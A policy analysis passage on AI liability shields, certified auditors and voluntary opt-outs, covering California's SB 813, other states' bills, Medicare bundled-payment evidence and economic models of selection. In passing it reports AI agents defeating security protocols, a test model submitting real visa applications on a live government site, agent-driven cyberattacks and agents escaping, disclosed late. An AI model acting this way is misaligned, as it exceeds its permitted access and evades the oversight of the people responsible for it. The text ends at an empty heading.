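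OpenAI took the opposite side from its trade association. *Newsom’s big AI swings put 2028 in focus* (2026), an Axios story reposted by Ya Libnan, reports that by late September both OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed SB 813 and its companion AB 1405, which sets up a registry of AI auditors. OpenAI had changed its position on California's bills only the week before. A large developer that already pays for outside testing would lose little if audits became normal, while a smaller software company might face a new expense. That would explain the split, though public alarm about AI was also rising that month.

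### What followed the governor's order

State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which Newsom issued on 18 September, soon after signing SB 813, cites AI agents that worked to defeat security protocols and apparent attempts to make biological weapons with AI products. SB 813 gives the Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for IVOs. The order brought this deadline forward to 1 May 2027 and set a deadline of 1 December 2027 for key work on the auditor registry, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*. Newsom also asked for advice by 16 November on whether frontier developers should have independent auditors on site, and whether the law should require a way to shut their models down in an emergency.

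The agency's report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, recommends making independent assessment compulsory for the major developers. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, licensed IVOs would turn state standards into test procedures, assess models continuously and give regulators their unredacted findings. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that the state should consider assigning auditors to developers instead of letting developers hire their own. CalMatters lists no protection from lawsuits among the recommendations, and the state would not need to offer it as an incentive if audits were compulsory for every large developer.

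Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) lists Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, among the four experts who advised on the report. Ball had drawn heavily on a paper about competing private regulators by Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. In their design, firms had to have a regulator but could choose and change it. Ball made the arrangement optional and added the liability shield to attract firms. The November report returns to a mandatory arrangement, and firms would also lose their choice of auditor if the state assigned auditors.

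None of this is law yet. The recommendations need legislation, and legislators could propose new bills only from 7 December 2026. Newsom's successor, Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, will probably decide whether to sign them.

### Other states and Congress

Illinois considered a liability shield with much easier conditions. SB 3444 would have protected a frontier developer that had published its safety reports and had not caused the harm recklessly or on purpose, without requiring certification by an outside body. The new state laws already require such reports from the largest developers, so the shield would mostly have rewarded them for what they had to do anyway. Illinois instead enacted SB 315, which has no such shield.

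Texas has a limited defence in force. Its 2025 AI law bans certain intentional abuses, such as building a system to encourage self-harm. A company escapes liability if it discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with a recognised risk framework, such as the generative AI framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, so the defence does not protect against private lawsuits. Unlike a certificate issued in advance, it also rewards a company for finding its own mistakes.

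| Scheme | Reward | Condition | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball's proposal | No tort liability for other people's misuse | Meet a private body's standards; no recklessness, deceit or gross negligence | Licensed private body, yearly |
| SB 813, March 2025 | Near-total immunity for injury and property damage | Certified model; no intentional misconduct | Private body designated by the attorney general |
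| SB 813, May 2025 | Presumption of reasonable care | Certified model | Same |
| SB 813, as signed | A court treats the audit as relevant evidence | An audit that follows an identified standard | An auditor; the state designates IVOs |
| Illinois SB 3444 | Protection from liability | Published safety reports; harm not reckless or intentional | Nobody in advance; a court after the harm |
| Texas | Defence against the attorney general | Violation found in the company's own review; recognised risk framework followed | The company, then the attorney general or a court |

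Several other states have considered private verification. In its letter against SB 813, which the Assembly committee quotes, TechNet lists a proposal for IVOs in Ohio's HB 628 and a pilot programme in Connecticut's SB 5. It complains that developers may face a different set of "best practices" in each state. Virginia has passed a law that only orders a study.

More recent proposals tend to require audits rather than reward them. Under the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that two members of Congress released in June 2026, federally licensed IVOs would examine large frontier developers twice a year. According to the Assembly committee's summary, the federal centre that licensed the IVOs could refer problems to the attorney general. A Massachusetts Senate bill would require independent evaluations of the models themselves every four months. Anthropic supports it, and OpenAI supports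 a narrower version. When large developers accept compulsory audits, it is harder to argue that the state must offer them immunity to get audits done.

### Relief for companies that report incidents

The federal government has tried a different approach, in which companies would gain some protection by disclosing what went wrong. In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website after the practice version of the form failed to load. The White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, then announced that developers must disclose incidents immediately and move quickly to repair any harm (Hoefer 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). The task force put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a reporting process.

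A month later, at a White House meeting on 12 November, task force officials advised agencies to limit legal liability for cybersecurity incidents for the next 12 months, with a possible extension. The aim was to encourage AI companies to report serious incidents, according to *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, an account of a Bloomberg story in the Egyptian newspaper Shorouk News. An unnamed official told Bloomberg that the agencies' older standards for taking action might be out of date and might discourage companies from sharing what they knew.

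Other reports disagree about who would benefit. The Reuters story, which relies on an administration statement, says the task force is discussing legal relief for operators of critical infrastructure, such as banks and energy companies, that disclose attacks on them. Geller's *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* likewise describes relief for companies whose defences AI has overwhelmed. *IA : les États-Unis veulent laisser les modèles jouer en paix* (2026), from the French technology publication LeMagIT, says instead that agencies should go easy on AI companies whose models carry out the attacks.

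The advice was probably meant mainly for victims of attacks. Geller quotes a passage about organisations that until recently had "reasonable protections in place", which describes a hacked bank much better than a developer whose agent carried out an attack. AI companies can also be victims, which may explain some of the confusion. A hacked bank may hide an attack for fear of a fine, so relief could encourage it to share information that protects other banks, but relief for the developer of the attacking model would weaken its incentive to keep the model from escaping.

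In either case, relief will encourage reporting only if companies must report to get it. If an agency spares every company that suffers an AI-driven attack, a company that hides the attack and is later found out is treated as well as one that reports it at once. Reuters notes that AI firms disclosed some of their agents' escapes weeks or months late, and a few only after outside researchers had found them. But California already requires large developers to report the most serious incidents. Federal relief for those same reports would reward developers for obeying state law, and could change behaviour only for incidents outside the state's narrow definitions.

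Agencies can promise only to hold back their own enforcement. They cannot stop an injured person or a state from suing. In the week that Newsom released the California recommendations, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over cyberattacks by its agents. A developer deciding whether to report an incident to Washington would have to consider that the report might help another party's case against it.

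## Which firms choose an opt-out?

Folding the cost of the check into the cost of the alternative standard simplifies the earlier inequality for when a firm takes an opt-out. Let c be what the default obligation costs the firm, a the cost of the alternative standard including the check, and R the reward. The firm joins when

R + c − a > 0.

The test for society is different, because most of the harm that a firm prevents would have fallen on other people. Society gains when

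h > (a − c) + λR,

where h is the extra harm that the firm avoids by joining, and λ is what it costs society to raise each dollar of the reward. The reward itself only moves money from the state to the firm. But taxes discourage some useful work and trade, so a public dollar costs society slightly more than a dollar. Einav, Finkelstein and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary Regulation*, a study of how the American government pays hospitals, put the extra cost at 15 cents and called that conservative.

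In society's test, c should include only real resources, such as staff time. It should exclude any fine the firm avoids, because the state would have received the money the firm saves.

### Four invented firms

Suppose a state charges firms A, B and C a safety levy that doesn't change how they behave. They owe the levy whether or not they take the opt-out, so c is zero, but a firm that meets a safety standard gets $50 million back. Firm D is in a different scheme, where the default obligation does reduce harm and there is no rebate.

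| Firm | Extra cost of switching (a − c) | Rebate (R) | Firm's gain from joining | Extra harm avoided (h) | Society's gain if it joins, before the cost of raising R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $5m | $50m | $45m | $0 | −$5m |
| B | $40m | $50m | $10m | $120m | $80m |
| C | $150m | $50m | −$100m | $300m | $150m |
| D | −$30m | none | $30m | −$40m | −$10m |

A and B join. A already met the standard, so it spends $5 million just to prove it, and its whole rebate is a windfall. B has to change its conduct. Their joining leaves society $75 million better off in total. The state pays out $100 million in rebates, and if each public dollar costs an extra 15 cents, the gain falls to $60 million.

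C stays out, although it could avoid more harm than A and B combined. A rebate above $150 million would attract it, but the state would then have to pay A and B more, unless it could offer each firm a different amount.

D joins because the alternative standard costs it $30 million a year less than the default, but the switch causes $40 million more harm. This loss would not appear in any public budget, since the state pays D nothing. Illinois guards against this case by requiring a federal rule to be substantially equivalent to its own before a developer can rely on it.

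### Levels and slopes

Firm A joins through selection on levels. It has almost nothing to change, so its R + c − a is positive. Firm B joins through selection on slopes, because it has to change but can do so for less than the reward. Most real firms are a mixture of the two, and Einav and colleagues' model separates them.

In their model, a public insurer normally pays for each service separately but offers hospitals a fixed price, b, for everything connected with an operation. A hospital whose usual bill is y gains b − y if it accepts and changes nothing. This is the level effect. The hospital can also cut its costs and keep what it saves. Cutting costs by e takes effort worth e²/2ω, where ω is larger for hospitals that find savings easily. A hospital keeps cutting until the last dollar saved takes a dollar of effort, which happens when e = ω. It has then saved ω and spent ω/2 on effort,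 so the slope effect is a net gain of ω/2. The hospital joins when

(b − y) + ω/2 > 0,

and society gains when

−λ(b − y) + ω/2 > 0.

The slope effect is the same in both conditions. The level effect makes the hospital more likely to join, but each dollar of it costs society λ dollars. If λ is 0.15, a hospital that would gain $2,000 per operation without changing anything is worth enrolling only if it also makes net savings of more than $300 per operation.

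A voluntary scheme therefore works best when firms differ mainly in how much it costs them to change. If they differ mainly in their starting points, the same offer mostly rewards firms for what they already do. In the hospital scheme, starting points drove most decisions about whether to take part.

This model leaves out a further problem with safety schemes. A hospital keeps the money it saves, so the hospitals with the most to gain from changing are also those where change is worth most to society. But a developer that prevents a cyberattack on a bank keeps none of the money the bank saves. Selection on slopes therefore attracts the firms that can change cheaply, even if change would do more good elsewhere. B joined and C did not, although society would have gained nearly twice as much from C joining.

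### Why a liability shield attracts riskier firms

A flat rebate is worth the same to every firm, but the value of a shield from lawsuits depends on how much the firm expects to pay in damages. If a firm expects to pay L a year and the shield removes a share s of that, its reward is R = sL. (To avoid counting damages twice, c no longer includes them.) A more dangerous firm expects to pay more in damages, so it gets a larger reward for the same certificate.

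In a hypothetical example, a careful developer expects to pay $10 million a year in damages and a risky one expects to pay $100 million. A certificate costs either of them $15 million. A flat rebate of $20 million would attract both. Full immunity would attract only the risky developer, which would gain $85 million a year, while the careful one would lose $5 million by joining. The state would pay nothing for the immunity, but people harmed by the risky developer would lose $100 million a year in compensation.

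A cap on liability can tilt the reward further towards companies that could cause the most damage. *Resourced Authority* (2026), a proposal for giving affected communities a say over AI agents, includes a safe harbour that limits a company's liability to the amount of a bond it has posted in advance. With a $50 million bond, a company whose worst accident would cost $40 million gains nothing from the cap, while one that could cause a $2 billion accident gains a great deal. The proposal limits this danger by applying the cap only when a verifier can confirm that the conduct stayed within agreed bounds. A company that could not prove what its agents had done would still face unlimited liability.

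The tilt towards risky firms disappears if the standard costs them enough to meet. Suppose the careful developer could meet it for $5 million but the risky one would have to spend $120 million rebuilding its systems. Under full immunity, the careful developer would now gain $5 million by joining and the risky one would lose $20 million. In general, safer firms value the route more if each extra dollar of expected damages raises the cost of the standard by more than s, which is a full dollar under full immunity. In the earlier made-up case about California's SB 813, the presumption of reasonable care removed 20% of the expected loss and the audit admitted as evidence removed 4%, so the cost would only have to rise by more than 20 cents or 4 cents. Weak protection is therefore less likely to select the riskiest firms, but it also gives every firm less reason to join.

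A standard that consists mainly of published documents costs a careless developer about as much to meet as a careful one. Illinois's unsuccessful SB 3444, which offered a liability shield in return for published safety reports, was close to the worst design for separating the two. Its exclusion of reckless harm would have helped somewhat, because a developer that expected a court to find it reckless would have expected little protection.

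Two other things could weaken the tilt. A firm cannot pay more than it owns, so a very dangerous startup with $30 million in assets may value immunity less than a moderately risky company worth billions. Some developers may also be able to pass the cost of lawsuits on to their customers. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a company that supplies an AI model to other businesses. In one version, the supplier recovers all of its liability costs through higher access fees, and neither profits nor investment in safety change. Such a supplier would gain nothing from immunity, because its customers already cover those costs.

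The same model also applies to what firms do after they join. Extra liability encourages firms to invest in safety because accidents cost them more, but it also lowers profits, leaving less to invest. Which effect is larger depends on the costs involved. A liability shield would reverse both effects, removing a reason to invest in safety but leaving the firm with more money. The extra money probably matters most to firms that are short of it, so it is a weak argument for shielding the largest developers.

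A legislature also has to guess h before it can tell whether a shield is worth offering. The Institute for Law & AI's *Liability and Insurance Comments* (2025), sent to California's working group on frontier models, calls safe harbours risky because nobody knows how large the dangers are or how well the safety measures work. It argues that the case for liability is particularly strong where the injured person had no dealings with the company and could not have negotiated terms. A state can cancel a rebate the next year if it achieves nothing, but it would find it much harder to withdraw immunity for an accident that has already happened.

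### When joining shows that a firm is safe

Customers and regulators can learn something from a firm's decision to join if joining is worthwhile for safe firms but not for unsafe ones. This requires the standard to be cheaper for safer firms to meet. *Labels* (2026), a theoretical paper on certificates, starts from that assumption. In the example above, the certificate cost the careful developer $5 million and the risky one $120 million, so any flat reward between those amounts would attract only the careful developer. A reward of $150 million would attract both, and the certificate would then show only that both now met the standard. Having both meet it may be better for the public if the check is sound.

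A firm's own declaration is less reliable when the reward is large. *Reputation and institutional certification as complementary trust mechanisms* (2026) models an online market where good sellers can make claims about themselves or pay an outside body to certify them. Self-made claims separate good sellers from bad ones only while a trusted item sells for less than a certain price. Above that price, either good sellers turn to the outside certifier or buyers face a mixture of honest and dishonest claims. AI developers differ greatly from online sellers, but the same logic applies. A declaration may be good enough if it only saves a developer some duplicate paperwork, but many more firms would be tempted to make it falsely if it protected them from a billion-dollar legal claim.

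An opt-out can also sort firms correctly and still leave society worse off. With a rebate of $30 million instead of $50 million, only A would have joined the levy scheme. That would have identified the one firm that was already safe, but society would have lost $5 million. The state would benefit from that information only if it acted on it, for instance by charging more to the firms that stayed out.

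### How joining can spread

*Adverse Selection as a Policy Instrument* (Cicala, Hémous and Olsen, 2023) proposes a tax on pollution that a government can measure in total but cannot trace to individual firms. By default, each firm pays a tax based on the average emissions of the firms that have not certified theirs. A firm can instead pay to certify its emissions and be taxed on those. The cleanest firms certify first, which raises the average among the rest, so the state raises their tax and more of them want to certify.

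Suppose five firms of equal size cause $10 million, $20 million, $30 million, $40 million and $100 million of harm a year. The state knows only that the total is $200 million, so it charges each firm $40 million. A firm can instead pay $5 million to certify its own harm and be charged for that amount. The three least harmful firms certify, since even the $30 million firm would pay only $35 million in all. The remaining two cause an average of $70 million of harm, so the state now charges each of them that. The $40 million firm then certifies too. The last firm has no reason to certify, but the state can work out its harm by subtraction and charges it the full $100 million.

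Firms stop certifying when the next firm would gain less from escaping the group average than it would spend on certification. If certification were free, it would reveal every firm's harm. If it cost $28 million, only the $10 million firm would certify in the first round. The charge on each of the other four would then rise to $47.5 million, but the $20 million firm would stay with them because certifying would cost it $48 million in all.

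That second case has another possible outcome. If the four least harmful firms had all certified at once, none would want to give up certification, because the charge on uncertified firms would be $100 million. A state that adjusts its charge one round at a time never reaches that outcome. Cicala and colleagues rule out this problem by assuming that the gap between a firm and the average of the dirtier ones shrinks as one moves up the ranking. That assumption fails in this example because one firm is so much worse than the others, and the harm from AI may be just as concentrated.

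Firms also tend to certify too much, because each ignores how its certification raises the tax on uncertified firms. In the example with $5 million certificates, four firms spend $20 million on certification, and the state still collects $200 million in total. If no firm changes its conduct or output, the $20 million is wasted. Certification helps only when certified firms cut their harm to reduce their own charge, or when cleaner firms expand and take business from dirtier ones. Cicala and colleagues therefore recommend a tax on certification itself.

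The possible gains are large where firms differ greatly. In American oil and gas production, 15% of sites account for 70% of methane emissions. For wells drilled in 2019 in the Permian Basin, the largest American oil field, Cicala and colleagues calculate that a tax on output would gain society about $60 million, while a tax on each site's emissions would gain $1.2 billion. They expect voluntary certification to come close to the larger gain. Their exact calculation gives a methane cut of about 54%, and the 80% cut they advertise rests on an approximation. These figures all come from simulations, since no government had run the scheme.

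Firms that stay out face less pressure if they can sell elsewhere. In a simulation of Brazilian steel exports to rich countries, the dirtiest producers avoided the border charge by selling at home. The charge produced a gain of $714 million with no certification option. Adding the option lowered the gain to $692 million, but a well-chosen tax on certification raised it to $866 million.

In the 2022 version of the paper, Hémous, Cicala and Olsen suggest other uses, such as letting drivers certify their odometers and pay tax by the mile. The idea would be harder to apply to AI safety because the scheme depends on knowing the total harm, and no regulator can measure the expected harm from catastrophes that have not happened. No current AI safety law charges developers that decline a voluntary route according to that group's average risk. SB 813 may have a similar but weaker effect by putting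 pressure on unaudited developers in court, and insurers could add to it by charging those developers more.

### Voluntary commitments in a race

A developer may care about whether its rivals join, as well as about its own costs. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models two developers racing for a large prize. In each round, a developer works either safely, at speed 1 and at some cost, or unsafely, at a higher speed v and at no cost. If the winner has worked unsafely, it may suffer a disaster and lose everything. The probability of disaster rises with the number of unsafe rounds, up to p for a developer that never worked safely.

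When the prize is much larger than any other payoff, the other payoffs can be ignored. If the prize is worth 1, two safe developers get half each. Two unsafe developers also split it, but they work v times as fast and lose their winnings with probability p, so each earns v(1 − p)/2 over the same period. Both do better by being safe if p is above 1 − 1/v. But a developer that is unsafe against a safe rival takes the whole prize, so unsafe behaviour spreads unless p is above 1 − 1/(3v). If unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast, the thresholds are 33% and 78%. When p is between them, developers race unsafely although they would all be better off being safe.

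Han and colleagues then let the two developers commit to safety before they start. The commitment holds only if both agree, and only a developer that breaks it can be punished. This produces five strategies:

- AS-in commits and keeps its word, works unsafely if the rival won't commit, and never punishes a cheat.
- AS-out refuses to commit but always works safely.
- AU-in commits and then cheats.
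- AU-out refuses to commit and works unsafely.
- PS behaves like AS-in but also punishes cheats, slowing them down at some cost to its own speed.

In a simulated population of 100 developers that tended to copy the more successful ones, AU-out was the most common strategy when the risk was low, PS when it was intermediate, and AS-out when it was high. These were the best outcomes for the developers as a group at each level. Punishing all unsafe work did worse, because effective punishment suppressed that work even where the risk was low and speed benefited everyone. Results were similar when an outside institution did the punishing.

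Han and colleagues attribute the success at intermediate risk to PS working unsafely against anyone who won't commit, which stops a developer that refuses from exploiting a rival that was willing to commit. The refusing developer earns v(1 − p)/2 by working unsafely against PS, while two PS developers earn a half each, so PS does better once p passes the lower threshold of 33%. The reward for joining is that the rival also works safely, and the state pays nothing.

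The result depends on being able to catch and punish cheats without losing much speed. In one version, punishment cut a cheat's speed from 1.5 to 0.5 and the punisher's only from 1 to 0.7. When punishing reduced the punisher's speed to zero, some cheats survived.

The model supports opt-outs in AI law less than the paper's title suggests. In the model, a developer that refuses to commit faces no rules, whereas one that declines the federal route in Illinois remains under the state Act. More importantly, a disaster in the model harms only the developer that caused it. When Han and colleagues describe unsafe work as collectively better at low risk, they count only the developers in the race. If outsiders could also be hurt, speed would be worth the danger in fewer cases, and there would be less reason to leave developers free to refuse. Developers in the model also differ only in their strategies,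 so it cannot show whether careful or dangerous firms would be the first to commit.

A later experiment suggests that a firm's position in the race affects its choice. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had 338 people play a similar game in pairs, without the option to commit. Raising the maximum risk of a setback from 60% to 90% made no significant difference to how often players chose the unsafe option, and neither did their general attitude to risk. They were more likely to choose it if their opponent had just done so, which fits the conditional strategies in the earlier model. They also tended to choose it when they were behind. Both findings came from analyses the researchers had not planned. The evidence on falling behind is weaker, because the effect was statistically significant in only one of their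 two fullest specifications.

If developers behave in the same way, the burden of an alternative standard includes delay as well as staff and testing. A month's delay matters little to a developer with a comfortable lead, but a developer that is behind may see it as the end of its chance to catch up. This makes a higher for the developer that is behind, so it is more likely to refuse a standard that would slow it down, even if its models are no more dangerous than the leader's.

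## What happened when hospitals were allowed to leave a mandatory payment scheme?

Firms that decline a voluntary scheme seldom reveal how they would have behaved inside it. Medicare, the American public health insurance programme for elderly and disabled people, provided an exception. It forced hospitals into a new payment scheme for hip and knee replacements, then let many of them leave after less than two years. About three-quarters of those given the choice left. Whether a hospital left depended mostly on how the new price compared with its existing costs, and much less on how far it could cut those costs.

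### One price for the whole operation

Medicare paid for almost half a million hip and knee replacements in 2014. It normally pays the hospital a fixed amount for the stay, while the surgeon, the nursing facility and the nurse who visits the patient at home bill separately. A hospital therefore loses no money by sending a patient to recover in an expensive nursing facility instead of at home.

In April 2016, Medicare introduced Comprehensive Care for Joint Replacement, which set a single price for the operation and nearly all related care in the 90 days after the patient left hospital. Medicare still paid each provider's bills as before, but at the end of the year it compared the total with the price. If the price was $25,000 and bills for a hospital's patients averaged $24,000, the hospital received $1,000 per patient; if they averaged $26,000, it owed $1,000 per patient. Medicare capped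 these payments and collected no penalties in the first year.

The price was based on past bills, less a small discount. In the first two years, the hospital's own bills counted for two-thirds and the regional average for one-third. The regional share was due to rise to 100% for the last two years. A hospital that was already cheaper than its neighbours could therefore expect a bonus without changing anything.

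### From experiment to choice

Medicare began the scheme as a randomised trial across metropolitan areas, with 67 areas in the scheme and 104 in a control group after exclusions. It required hospitals in the 67 areas to take part and said the requirement would last five years.

In September 2016, 179 members of Congress, led by Tom Price, signed a letter calling mandatory participation unethical and unauthorised. Price later became health secretary, and in December 2017 Medicare made the scheme voluntary in 33 of the 67 areas. It chose the areas with the lowest past spending, so the evidence on which hospitals left comes from lower-spending areas.

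At the start of 2018, hospitals in those areas chose once whether to stay in the scheme for its remaining three years. Only 73 of 279 stayed, a typical rate for Medicare's voluntary payment schemes. Hospitals that did nothing went back to the old system, so some of the other 206 may have left only because they didn't act.

Einav and colleagues could therefore observe how the hospitals that left had behaved under the scheme, and the control areas showed how bills would have changed without it. Savings in the 33 areas did not fade during 2017, as they might have if hospitals had stopped trying once they expected to be free to leave. Excluding the 2017 data hardly changed the main results.

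### What the scheme changed

The compulsory scheme cut bills by about $800 per episode, or 3% of the control areas' average of about $25,300. Most of the saving came from lower spending on nursing facilities and similar institutions, because hospitals sent more patients straight home. Medicare's own spending did not fall detectably. Medicare had set prices close to what it would have paid anyway, so hospitals kept the savings.

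Einav and colleagues found no clear effect on readmissions or emergency visits. Complications did not rise significantly in their main analysis, but in another version they rose by 0.2 percentage points from a base of 1.1%. In their later calculations, the researchers assume that patients were no worse off.

Those calculations use a smaller estimate of the saving, about $250 per episode, which is a statistical model's average for the hospitals that later got a choice. The same model gives $485 for all hospitals. Both figures are lower than the trial's $800, partly because of which hospitals are included and partly because of how the model is structured. The scheme clearly reduced bills, but it is uncertain by how much.

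### Who stayed

Before the scheme began, the hospitals that later chose to stay billed an average of $26,146 per episode, about $1,600 less than those that later left. During the compulsory period, the stayers cut their bills by $791 and the leavers by $665. Both differences are in the direction the theory predicts, but only the difference in billing before the scheme was statistically significant.

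The best evidence that stayers responded more comes from bills for nursing facilities and similar institutions, which stayers cut by $518 and leavers by only $176. But even this gap shrank to about $110 and was no longer statistically significant when Einav and colleagues allowed each hospital to follow its own trend from 2010 onwards. The cuts in total bills were then almost identical, at $534 for stayers and $522 for leavers.

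The hospitals that stayed also had higher quality scores and were more likely to be for-profit. Only 4% were teaching hospitals, compared with 16% of those that left.

### Separating starting points from responses

A hospital's bills can fall by $1,000 because it worked to cut them or because it had an easy year. To separate the two, Einav and colleagues used control hospitals, where bills drift from year to year without any change in how Medicare pays. They subtracted the average drift from the average change at hospitals in the scheme to get the average response. Changes in bills also varied more among hospitals in the scheme than among controls, and the extra variation shows how much hospitals differed in their response. Finally, they compared each hospital's decision in 2018 with the one that would have earned it the most money.

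Among the hospitals that had a choice, expected bills under the old system had a standard deviation of about $5,000. The amount by which hospitals cut their bills in response to the scheme varied much less, with a standard deviation of $611, and half of the episodes took place at hospitals that cut their bills by $73 or less. Medicare's prices accounted for some of the variation in expected bills, but the gap between price and expected bill still had a standard deviation of $2,640. Only half of any cut counts towards a hospital's decision about whether to stay in the scheme, because the effort of making the cut offsets the other half.

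Consider two hypothetical hospitals that both have a price of $24,000 per episode. The first usually bills $23,000 and can't cut anything, so it stays and collects $1,000 per episode. The second usually bills $26,000 and could cut that by $1,600, at a cost of $800 in effort. If it stayed and made the cut, it would still lose $1,200, which is $400 over the price plus the $800 in effort, so it leaves and doesn't make the cut.

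But money explains only part of why hospitals stayed or left. According to the model, hospitals that would have profited from staying treated fewer than a quarter of the patients, but those that actually stayed treated 37%. Prices were low almost everywhere. The published figures imply that stayers received about $1,200 less per episode than they would have billed under the old system, while leavers would have received about $2,300 less. The price was therefore generous for only a minority of stayers, and for the rest it was low but generally not as low as for the hospitals that left.

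### Was the voluntary version worth having?

Einav and colleagues compared both versions of the scheme with the old system, counting each dollar Medicare saved as worth an extra 15 cents to society.

| | Episodes covered | Medicare spending per episode | Net savings from changed care | Total gain to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old system | 0% | $25,517 | $0 | $0 |
| Compulsory scheme | 100% | $23,659 | $123 | $402 |
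| Voluntary scheme | 39% | $25,055 | $58 | $127 |

The voluntary scheme was better than no scheme, but letting hospitals leave gave up $275 per episode in benefit to society. Most of the compulsory scheme's advantage came from paying hospitals less. It would have cut their profits by more than $1,700 per episode, and the lower payments counted as a gain to society only because a dollar held by Medicare was given more weight than a dollar held by a hospital. If the two are weighted equally, only the savings from changed care count, and the voluntary scheme still achieved less than half the savings of the compulsory one.

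Better prices would have helped a little. In a simulation of the voluntary scheme, the actual prices gained society $133 per episode, which differs slightly from the figure in the table. Prices that followed each hospital's expected bill as closely as possible would have gained $150, and prices set with perfect foresight $155. If Medicare had offered every hospital the same price, the gain would have been $91. The actual prices therefore achieved 71% of the feasible improvement over a single price. Einav and colleagues put this at 66%, but their calculation uses the figure for perfect foresight. A single price that covered only care outside the hospital would have done almost as well as the actual prices, because it left out hospital charges, which varied a great deal even though the scheme gave hospitals little reason to change them.

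These results depend on how one treats the hospitals' unexplained reasons for leaving or staying, which the model captures in a separate term averaging about −$7,700 per episode. If that term is a real cost, such as hiring staff to follow patients after discharge, Einav and colleagues calculate that mandatory participation would have cost society $7,318 per episode, while the voluntary scheme would have produced a gain of $8,925. If the term reflects inertia, it should be left out, as it is in the table.

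The truth is probably between the two but much closer to the table. An average hidden cost of $7,700 on a $25,000 episode is hard to believe, and the estimate is very imprecise. But hospitals surely had some costs that the data did not capture, and even $300 per episode would have wiped out most of the advantage of mandatory participation.

### Why the first version found a loss

In a 2020 working paper, Einav and colleagues concluded that the voluntary scheme made society worse off by $179 per episode. The published version reported a gain of $127 instead. Their estimate of the savings from changed care fell only from about $72 to $58, and nearly all of the reversal came from different figures for what Medicare paid.

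The working paper had no data on bills or prices from 2018, the first year hospitals could choose whether to stay. Bills had been falling, so Einav and colleagues assumed they would fall again. On that assumption, the average price was only $85 below the average expected bill, hospitals with low bills appeared to be collecting large windfalls, and the voluntary scheme appeared to raise Medicare's spending by $1,682 per episode. Actual 2018 bills were about $1,100 higher than forecast and prices about $700 lower, so most of the apparent windfall disappeared, even though the same hospitals had stayed in the scheme.

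The two errors together came to about 7% of the average bill, enough to change the conclusion about the whole scheme. The finding that compulsory participation did better than voluntary participation was more robust. Leaving aside the unexplained reasons, its advantage was $393 in the first version and $275 in the second.

### A scheme that hospitals had to ask to join

Hospitals in the joint-replacement trial had already spent almost two years in the scheme when they chose whether to stay, so they knew a lot about it. Firms usually have to choose without that experience. Gupta, Martinez and Navathe (2023), in *Selection and Causal Effects in Voluntary Programs*, studied an earlier Medicare scheme that was voluntary from its launch in 2013 and also set one price for an operation and the following 90 days of care. By the end of 2016, about 300 of some 2,530 eligible hospitals had joined it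 for hip and knee replacements.

The scheme based each hospital's price on its own past spending, adjusted for the national trend, less 2%. A hospital gained only by spending less than this price, even if it was already cheaper than its neighbours.

Earlier researchers compared the change in spending at hospitals that joined with the change at those that did not, and found savings of 3% to 5%. That comparison works only if spending would have changed by the same amount in both groups without the scheme. Gupta and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by comparing hospitals that had more to gain from joining with those that had less. The hospitals with more to gain had a large orthopaedic business in 2007 and high spending on patients after discharge, so they had more to cut and more patients over whom to spread the cost of cutting it. They were more likely to join, and their spending later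 fell faster than at other hospitals. From the size of these two differences, Gupta and colleagues estimated that joining cut spending by 11%, compared with 3% when they used the earlier method on the same data.

The method assumes that hospitals with more to gain would otherwise have followed the same trend as the rest. Gupta and colleagues found no sign of different trends before the scheme began. They also repeated the comparison for six other kinds of treatment and found no effect, which makes it less likely that these were simply better-run hospitals.

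Hospitals that would save more under the scheme were not detectably more likely to join. The estimated saving was 10% for hospitals that joined and 13% for all hospitals, so those that stayed out would probably have saved at least as much. But there was strong selection on how spending would have changed without the scheme. It would have fallen by about 7 percentage points less at the hospitals that joined than at the others.

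This explains why the ordinary comparison was so inaccurate. Suppose spending falls by 8% at the hospitals that stay out of the scheme, and would have fallen by only 1% without it at those that join. The scheme cuts the joiners' spending by a further 10 points, so it falls by 11% in total. The difference between the two groups is then only 3 points, well below the scheme's actual effect of 10 points.

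Windfalls do not seem to have been the main attraction. Because the target price followed the national trend, a hospital whose spending was falling more slowly than average would have missed its target if it had changed nothing. Fewer than 20% of hospitals would join only if the potential financial gain was high. In interviews by Medicare's contractor, more than half of respondents said they had joined mainly to learn.

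*Association Between Hospital Voluntary Participation, Mandatory Participation, or Nonparticipation in Bundled Payments* (Liao, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) found no difference in spending reductions between hospitals that volunteered and hospitals required to join, according to Managed Healthcare Executive's *Study Finds No Spending Difference Between Voluntary, Mandated Bundled Payment Programs* (2021). The study was testing the common assumption that volunteers save more. Its result fits the lack of sorting on gains, but it is weaker evidence because the two groups were in schemes with different prices.

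The two Medicare schemes probably produced different kinds of selection for two reasons. In the trial, hospitals gained if their costs were low for their region, so their initial costs mattered a great deal. Hospitals in the trial had also learned what the scheme would cost them, whereas those in the earlier scheme were guessing. There is no strong evidence in either case that the hospitals best able to change were the ones that took part.

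The earlier scheme also harmed patients in a way that Medicare did not monitor. Gupta and colleagues found a large increase in the chance that a patient needed a second operation to repair the first, although deaths and the other quality measures that Medicare monitored did not get worse.

### What carries over to AI developers

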